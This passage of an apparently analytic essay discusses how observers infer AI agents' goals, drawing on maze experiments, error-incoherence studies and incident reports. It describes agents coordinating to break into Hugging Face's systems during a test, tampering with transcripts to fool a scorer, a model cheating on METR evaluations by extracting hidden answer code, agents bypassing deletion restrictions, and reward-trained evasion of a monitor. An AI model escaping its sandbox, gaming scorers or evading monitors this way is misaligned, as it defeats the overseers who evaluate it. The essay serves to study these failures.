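The method also requires the observer to list the skills a task involves. The crossed design described under "Experiments that match the surrogate to the agent's ability" needs no such list, but it needs many surrogates. The list is short for stacking blocks, but an AI system that writes software may use skills that nobody thought to test. An untested skill could raise the score above 1. In the block task, for example, a model that found the true block heights in a file would beat a ceiling based on its measuring errors. A score above 1 would at least show the observer that the list was incomplete, whereas a comparison with surrogates might count the unexpected skill as evidence of a different goal.

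### Mazes of equal difficulty

Another way to separate ability from goal is to change what each goal requires while keeping the task equally hard. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. No part of the maze was hidden, because even the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly in partly hidden mazes, and such failures would have made it hard to tell whether a model was unable to reach the goal or was not pursuing it.

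A move counted as accurate if it lay on a shortest path. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on 7 by 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids, and from 100% on grids without obstacles to 66.6% on those with the most walls. A model that made less effort on long tasks could produce the same pattern, although inability is the more obvious explanation.

They then reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped its start and goal. These changes kept the maze's size, wall density and shortest path length the same. Across 300 pairs of mazes, none of the four changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's success or accuracy.

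Such changes can distinguish goals without a surrogate. Suppose the marked square is in the top right corner of a maze, so an agent that wants to reach the marked square and one that wants to reach the top right corner make the same moves. After a clockwise rotation, the marked square is at the bottom right, and the two agents head for different places. An unskilled agent that wants the marked square should do about as badly as before, because the task is no harder. Its performance can therefore be compared with its own performance in the original maze instead of with a surrogate's.

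Mazes that are equally hard for a perfect solver are not necessarily equally hard for a language model. A horizontal corridor appears as neighbouring symbols on one line of text, while a vertical one spreads over many lines. If rotation had lowered the model's accuracy, the cause could have been trouble reading the text or a preference for one side of the maze.

Finding no difference is easier to interpret, but an average can hide a tendency. If the starts and goals are placed at random, a model that tends to drift upwards will do better after some rotations and worse after others, and the gains and losses may cancel out. An observer can check for this by grouping the mazes by goal direction and comparing the groups.

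#### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model would pursue something other than the goal in its instructions. In one kind of maze, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now served no purpose. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of the moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key.

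About half of random moves would bring an agent closer to any given object, so 75% suggests a real but moderate attraction to the key. That figure is probably based on fewer than a hundred inaccurate moves, because 97.2% of all moves were accurate and the researchers stopped each run after 30 moves. Many of the inaccurate moves may also have come from a few runs, since a detour to the key takes several steps.

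An agent with a strong second goal of collecting keys would have picked up the key in nearly every run, so if the model has such a goal, it is weak. But the model may instead have made a mistake about how to reach the goal. Its instructions explained that keys open doors, stressed that it must collect the key before it could open a door, and included an example map with a key and a door. A model that applied this rule without checking for a door would fetch the key only as a step toward the goal. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override this association.

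Several changes to the experiment could help distinguish a second goal from a mistake. An observer could leave the rules about doors out of the instructions, or state that the maze has no door. If the model then ignored the key, a mistake would be the better explanation. The observer could also lengthen the detour. An agent that values keys should skip the key when the detour is too long, while one that thinks it needs the key should fetch it at almost any distance. Finally, the observer could raise the model's reasoning setting, which was at its lowest, because more time to think should reduce mistakes.

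In a further test, two equally short paths led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This would show a bias towards the key if the model otherwise chose evenly between the paths, but it might have favoured that path anyway. The researchers compared these runs with runs in identical mazes without the key. The squares the model visited in each pair of runs overlapped by 66% on average, but two runs of the same maze would also differ somewhat because the model chooses its moves partly at random. The success rates, 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, are too close to show an effect in about 100 runs.

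#### Wrong beliefs about the maze

An agent can also make a wrong move because it has a false belief about its surroundings. To look for such beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activity and predicts what each square of the maze contains. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

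The researchers then worked out the shortest paths on the map the probe produced. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on this map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The percentage makes the evidence for this conclusion look stronger than it is. On the smallest grids, about 1.3% of all moves were right only on the probe's map, while 8.6% were right only in the real maze. On the largest grids, the figures were about 12.8% and 13.1%. If the model acted on exactly the probe's map, hardly any moves would be right only in the real maze. The probe's map is probably an imprecise copy of the information the model uses, and some wrong moves would look right on any imprecise map.

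Arghal and colleagues allowed for this blurring by accepting up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal. The resulting maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But accepting more positions makes more moves count as right, regardless of what the model represents internally. A better test would compare the probe's maps with maps that contain the same amount of error in random places.

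The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by copying in internal activity from a run in an altered maze. Copying a single layer's activity never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. So although the probe can read a map from one layer, the experiment does not show that the model's moves depend on the map in that layer.

Even so, probing could help where behaviour is ambiguous. The probe in this study detected only the agent, the goal, walls and open squares, but an observer could train another to detect doors and use it on the mazes with a useless key. If, whenever the model fetched the key, its activations indicated a door that wasn't there, this would suggest that it fetched the key by mistake rather than because it had a second goal.

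### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The pattern of a model's errors over many attempts may also provide evidence about its goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they act in ways that serve no goal. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

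error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". They associate a low value with systematic misalignment and a high value with accidents.

The table shows the calculation for a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. It uses the Brier score, one of three versions of the calculation that Hägele and colleagues tried. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one over all four options.

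| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though they did not test every model on every task. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the experiments do not settle how reasoning length and incoherence are related. Harder questions, for example, lead to both longer reasoning and more varied answers.

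Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. However, a model may reason for longer on the attempts where it is unsure, so longer reasoning may not be the cause.

As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal.

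#### Why bias does not show a goal

A model that always answers B may have the goal of misleading the user, or it may have learned a false fact. In either case, its answers have the same bias and no variance. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by the paper's definition.

Hägele and colleagues trained small and large networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, using the same objective and the same kind of demonstrations for all of them. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective faster than the ability to follow it over many steps. But the smaller networks eventually lost the correct path and stopped making progress, which reduced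 their variance. This failure of ability lowers error-incoherence, so it makes a network's errors look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

The opposite inference is also unreliable, because an agent can pursue a constant goal in varied ways. The model in the table that chooses equally among B, C and D might be trying to give a wrong answer, but a third of its error is variance. With 99 wrong answers, the share would be almost half. The open-ended safety questions have no correct answer to define the bias, so the researchers measured how much the answers varied in a numerical representation of their meaning. An agent that argued for the same end in many ways could have high variance on this measure.

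An observer can test whether a bias comes from inability by making the missing ability unnecessary. If the model always answers B because it has learned a false fact, supplying the true one should correct the answer. If it still answers B, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation.

The tasks in the study gave the models little opportunity to show another goal. Hägele and colleagues believed none of their tasks involved a badly specified objective. When the training objective is badly specified, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because the other errors shrink. RobertM also objects that the paper largely assumes models don't scheme deceptively. A scheming model might answer ordinary exam questions as well as it could, in which case its errors would reflect only its ability.

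Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can't show how often harmful behaviour occurs. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model is extremely incoherent by the definition but could still pursue goals that conflict with the user's. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He expects simple definitions and measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

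Very low bias is reassuring about the measured behaviour only if the tests include situations where a different goal would change the answer. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a related argument that variance combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measurement can objectively establish that an agent has a goal. They mainly criticize MacDermott and colleagues' 2024 definition, under which an agent is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a goal.

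One objection from Rajcic and Søgaard is that such a definition can confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. In a maze without cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering at random. A stone that cannot move raises a similar problem. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the approach of Everitt and colleagues could in theory solve it, because the ceiling accounts for the agent's limits. If the ceiling equals the random baseline, the formula divides by zero and gives no score, which is the right result for a stone.

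They also object that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. Observers can always add another condition to a goal's description, and the observed behaviour may fit both versions.

Other agents make the problem harder. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse has to consider what the second believes about the first, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

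Looking inside the agent does not remove their doubts, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without assuming that a goal inside each agent causes its behaviour.

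The best reply is practical, and they partly accept it. They discuss the view that goals are useful assumptions even if nobody can define them precisely, and they ask only that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. An observer with a short list of candidate goals only needs to know which one, combined with the agent's measured abilities, best predicts what the agent will do in new situations. This doesn't require a complete description of what the agent wants. Although the observer chooses the candidates, the agent's behavior determines whether the predictions come true.

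This reply also works for some of their examples. The observer can test whether the second mouse was bluffing by putting it in a maze alone, where it has no rival to deceive. If it goes straight to the cheese, a poor sense of smell cannot explain why it walked away earlier. The observer can also offer it bread to find out whether it wants cheese or any food. The observer could probably identify what each small network had learned without examining its weights, by giving it examples from both tasks and checking which ones it sorted correctly.

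The reply is less convincing when the observer cannot create a situation in which different goals would lead to different behavior. An agent that wants to help its users and one that wants to help them only until it can act without oversight may behave identically in every available test. Bellot and colleagues' limits on prediction make this worse, because even two agents with the same goal and the same competence in every test may act differently in a new environment.

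## Reading goals from what deployed and tested systems did

After an incident, an observer usually has to infer an AI agent's goal from a situation that nobody designed to tell goals apart. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during what should have been an isolated cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

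### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

The ExploitGym test gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. The instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. Its developers estimate that the intended method cannot work on 30% to 40% of the programs, which means many agents had a task they could not complete within the rules.

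OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they knew how to produce the flag for any task. They held back from submitting flags because they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by a forbidden method. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they had. Their belief was still reasonable because the test's public code does include this check, as one reader pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

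Agents that could already pass the test spent days on other projects. An observer who knew how OpenAI scored the test, but not what the agents believed, would have wrongly concluded that they had some other goal. The mistake would come from overestimating what the agents knew, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the walk to a closed café.

Given the false belief, the evidence favours METR's reading. The agents already had the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have helped them little. They lacked a way to make their flags look legitimate. The attack grew out of projects to find one, and the agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scorer worked.

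METR also used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons. For each of the most relevant reasons, the table shows how an agent with only that goal would probably have behaved.

| Candidate goal | Agents that gave this reason, out of 100 | Probable behaviour of an agent with only this goal |
|---|---|---|
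| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 | Loses interest if Hugging Face holds nothing about the scorer |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 | Loses interest once it is sure that its task has no solution |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | Keeps gathering access after it can pass the test |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 | Joins only when another agent gives it work |
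| Help other agents | 21 | Gives up its own chance of passing if that helps the others |

Any of these goals could lead an agent to join. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% quickly joined. If an agent looking for solutions and one looking for information about the scorer would each join 90% of the time, seeing an agent join does not change the odds between those two goals.

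Behaviour that could have distinguished between the possible goals was often ambiguous too. Interest in Hugging Face fell after the search found nothing useful about the scorer, but a large share of the agents had also stopped running. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which suggests a wish to help. But this is weak evidence of altruism when an agent has almost nothing to lose, and the coordinators often recruited agents that had little of their budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

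Learning about the scorer and finding solutions were also both ways to get a passing score. An observer can be fairly confident that a particular agent wanted to pass without knowing which of the two mattered more to it. Knowing this would help predict what the agent would do next, because a complete set of answers would satisfy an agent that wanted solutions but not one that was worried about how it had obtained them.

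The agents also tried to alter their transcripts, which could have been meant either to fool the scorer or to hide from people. In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they were trying to fool the scorer. They showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, where any human reader could have found the plan, though an agent that wanted to hide from people would have had good reason to alter those too. The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering that they had missed.

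In the samples that METR checked, agents often acknowledged that they were acting outside the task, so misunderstanding the instructions is a poor explanation for the attack. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Stopping would have required no skill, and at least one agent refused to take part. These two facts rule out a lack of ability more convincingly than anything else in the transcripts, much as the permeable wall did for the agent trained on CoinRun.

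### How sure METR was

METR wrote only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. In the AI analysis, about 60% of the 100 agents were labeled as having this as their main motive, and about 30% as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR warns that it was often unclear which of these motives an agent had, and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have had different motives from those that started the attack.

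METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, some of which were millions of tokens long. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of this model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

Even a correct label describes only the reason an agent wrote down. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), cites evidence that such reasons can be incomplete. In one experiment, a hint often made models change their answer, but the models mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases.

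The best check would have been to run the agents again under changed conditions. Anthropic describes an automated version of this method, called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, and then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. For ExploitGym, an investigator could tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass should then submit their flags, while agents that wanted access to other systems should carry on.

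METR could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still available. But experiments on Sol would not have shown the deactivated model's goals, since models of similar size can have different goals.

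Such experiments have changed the interpretation of other incidents. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro broke an instruction to use only one tool after that tool had stopped working properly. It followed the instruction when told what to do if the tool malfunctioned. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking copied expected answers into a prompt that it was supposed to improve. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, and the post attributes the original copying to poor judgement.

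In the Kimi result, the model may have stopped because having to report on itself improved its judgement, or because it suggested that someone was watching. A model that wanted a high score without getting caught would also have stopped if it thought it was being watched. *Why did my model do that?* describes changing the prompt or environment as the most effective way to test a motive, but warns that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. It recommends combining several unrelated methods.

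The attack also shows that a surrogate can match each agent's ability and still be less capable than the group. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Run alone, a surrogate with the goal of passing the test and the same ability as one of these agents would probably have given up or submitted a doubtful answer. To match the group, an observer would have needed to run hundreds of copies that could communicate.

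### Measuring the ability of a model that cheats

To match a surrogate to a target agent, an observer first has to measure the agent's ability. A few weeks before the attack, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

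Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

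| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how the same attempts can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length:

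| Time a person would need | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% on four-hour tasks to 30% on 16-hour tasks, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the 50% point at about eight hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts raises this estimate to about 27 hours, but it then depends on only five attempts at 16 hours and three at 64. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80% on 64-hour tasks, so the tasks are too short to measure the time horizon.

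METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

#### Why the measurement presupposes a goal

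How cheating should be scored depends on what the model was trying to do. Counting it as failure measures how often the model completes tasks as instructed, but not whether it could have solved the tasks it cheated on, since it may never have tried to solve them honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model can get a high score by any means. Excluding attempts that involved cheating would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. But models tend to take more shortcuts on hard tasks, so this probably excludes many attempts that would have failed, which makes the model look more capable.

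METR treats this as a problem for measuring ability, but it also implies a problem for inferring goals. Because ability is relative to a goal, an observer needs to know an agent's goal to measure its ability, but also needs to know its ability to build surrogates that identify its goal.

In the simplified example, suppose the model's real goal is to get the highest score. An observer who counts cheating as failure concludes that the model has an eight-hour horizon and builds a score-seeking surrogate with the same horizon. This surrogate passes only 10% of the 64-hour tasks, while the model gets a passing score on eight of ten attempts, seven of them by cheating. The surrogate would do this well only about once in 2.7 million sets of ten attempts, so the observer would reject the correct goal.

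The observer can avoid this by estimating ability separately for each candidate goal. A surrogate for "solve the task as instructed" might need a horizon of eight hours or somewhat more, while a surrogate for "get the highest score" needs a much longer horizon. Measuring ability on tasks where cheating is impossible also helps, though a model can still hold back on these tasks, as it can on the subtasks that Everitt and colleagues used.

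Changing the instructions could also help, since METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. If a clearer prohibition made Sol cheat less and solve more tasks honestly, the extra successes would show an ability that the standard method had missed. If Sol cheated less but failed more tasks, it had probably been cheating because it could not solve them.

METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's visible misconduct, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An observer should expect good behaviour both from a model with no harmful goal and from one that can hide such a goal, so a record of good behaviour is weaker evidence about the goals of a more capable model.

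### Incidents that users reported

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in ordinary use of AI systems. They searched the social network X for posts about such behaviour that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation, then screened the posts, scored them and removed duplicates. A report counted as an incident if it scored at least 5 out of 9.

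Researchers identified 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, or about four per thousand. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold. The incidents included models ignoring direct instructions, getting around safeguards and lying to users. Some coding agents bypassed restrictions on deleting files and destroyed important ones. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

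The 698 incidents in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' report include both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned or covert without being both. Their definition of misalignment covers even a single action that goes against the user's intent. A model that lost track of an instruction could therefore behave in much the same way as one that deliberately ignored it.

The rise in incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people used these systems. Suppose people run a million agent sessions in a month, one in a thousand contains a mistake that looks like disobedience, and users post one in ten of these. Mistakes alone then produce 100 reports. If sessions grow fivefold, so do reports, even if the models stay the same. Comparing the reports with general discussion of scheming helps account for growing public interest, but not for growing use.

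Incompetence won't necessarily explain fewer of these incidents as models become more capable, because people give more capable agents longer tasks and more access to their files, which creates new opportunities for mistakes. To find out whether errors are becoming less common, researchers would have to test successive models on a fixed set of tasks with the same permissions.

#### Missing controls

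Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without checking how often similar combinations occurred by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs, and he asked whether the apes were just producing signs until they got a treat.

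Their criticism, which predates both the Hugging Face attack and *Scheming in the wild*, was aimed mainly at laboratory experiments. Reports from ordinary use avoid one weakness of those experiments, since no researcher invented a scenario to provoke the behaviour. But they lack a control condition, and users choose which conversations to post. METR's evidence also lacks a control group, but it is less selective, because METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

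Terrace's approach suggests a test for the reports from X. Researchers could score a random sample of complete agent sessions, including uneventful ones, in the same way. They could also score sessions by agents that follow instructions but make many mistakes. If these agents often reached 5 points, a high score would be poor evidence of a misaligned goal.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why even a complete transcript may leave the goal uncertain. To call a statement strategic deception, an observer must know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They consider determining these difficult at best and possibly underdetermined for current models, meaning the evidence may fit several answers equally well.

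A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. It may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, a learned habit becomes more likely. Similarly, reinforcement learning taught a model to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which got past a monitor that penalized mentions of nationality. The model might have planned to fool the monitor or acquired a reflex. The transcript of one summary could not distinguish these explanations, but testing the model in closely related situations could help.

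### What a comparison agent would add

An incident can show what an agent is able to do, and it can count against a candidate goal, as when the agent knowingly breaks a restriction it could easily have obeyed. It does not show how an agent with the same abilities but a different goal would have behaved. Researchers could get closer to an answer for the Hugging Face attack by training some copies of the model to pass tests only by permitted means, and others to pass by any means. They would then give both groups the same impossible tasks, with the same number of agents and the same ways to communicate, in a securely isolated copy of the environment.

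Suppose 85% of the score-seeking copies joined a simulated attack, but only 5% of the rule-following copies did. One target agent's decision to join would then favour score-seeking by 17 to 1. If 80% of the rule-following copies also joined, the odds would be nearly even. Group pressure or poor judgement under an impossible task could explain the attack without a goal of passing at any cost. Before relying on either result, the researchers would need to check that training had given the copies the intended goals.

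They would also have to compare whole groups, because the roughly 700 agents that joined the real attack read the same messages and encouraged one another. If a few persuasive messages convinced most of them, their decisions provide much less evidence than 700 independent choices would. Running each group several times would show how much the outcome depends on which agent speaks first.
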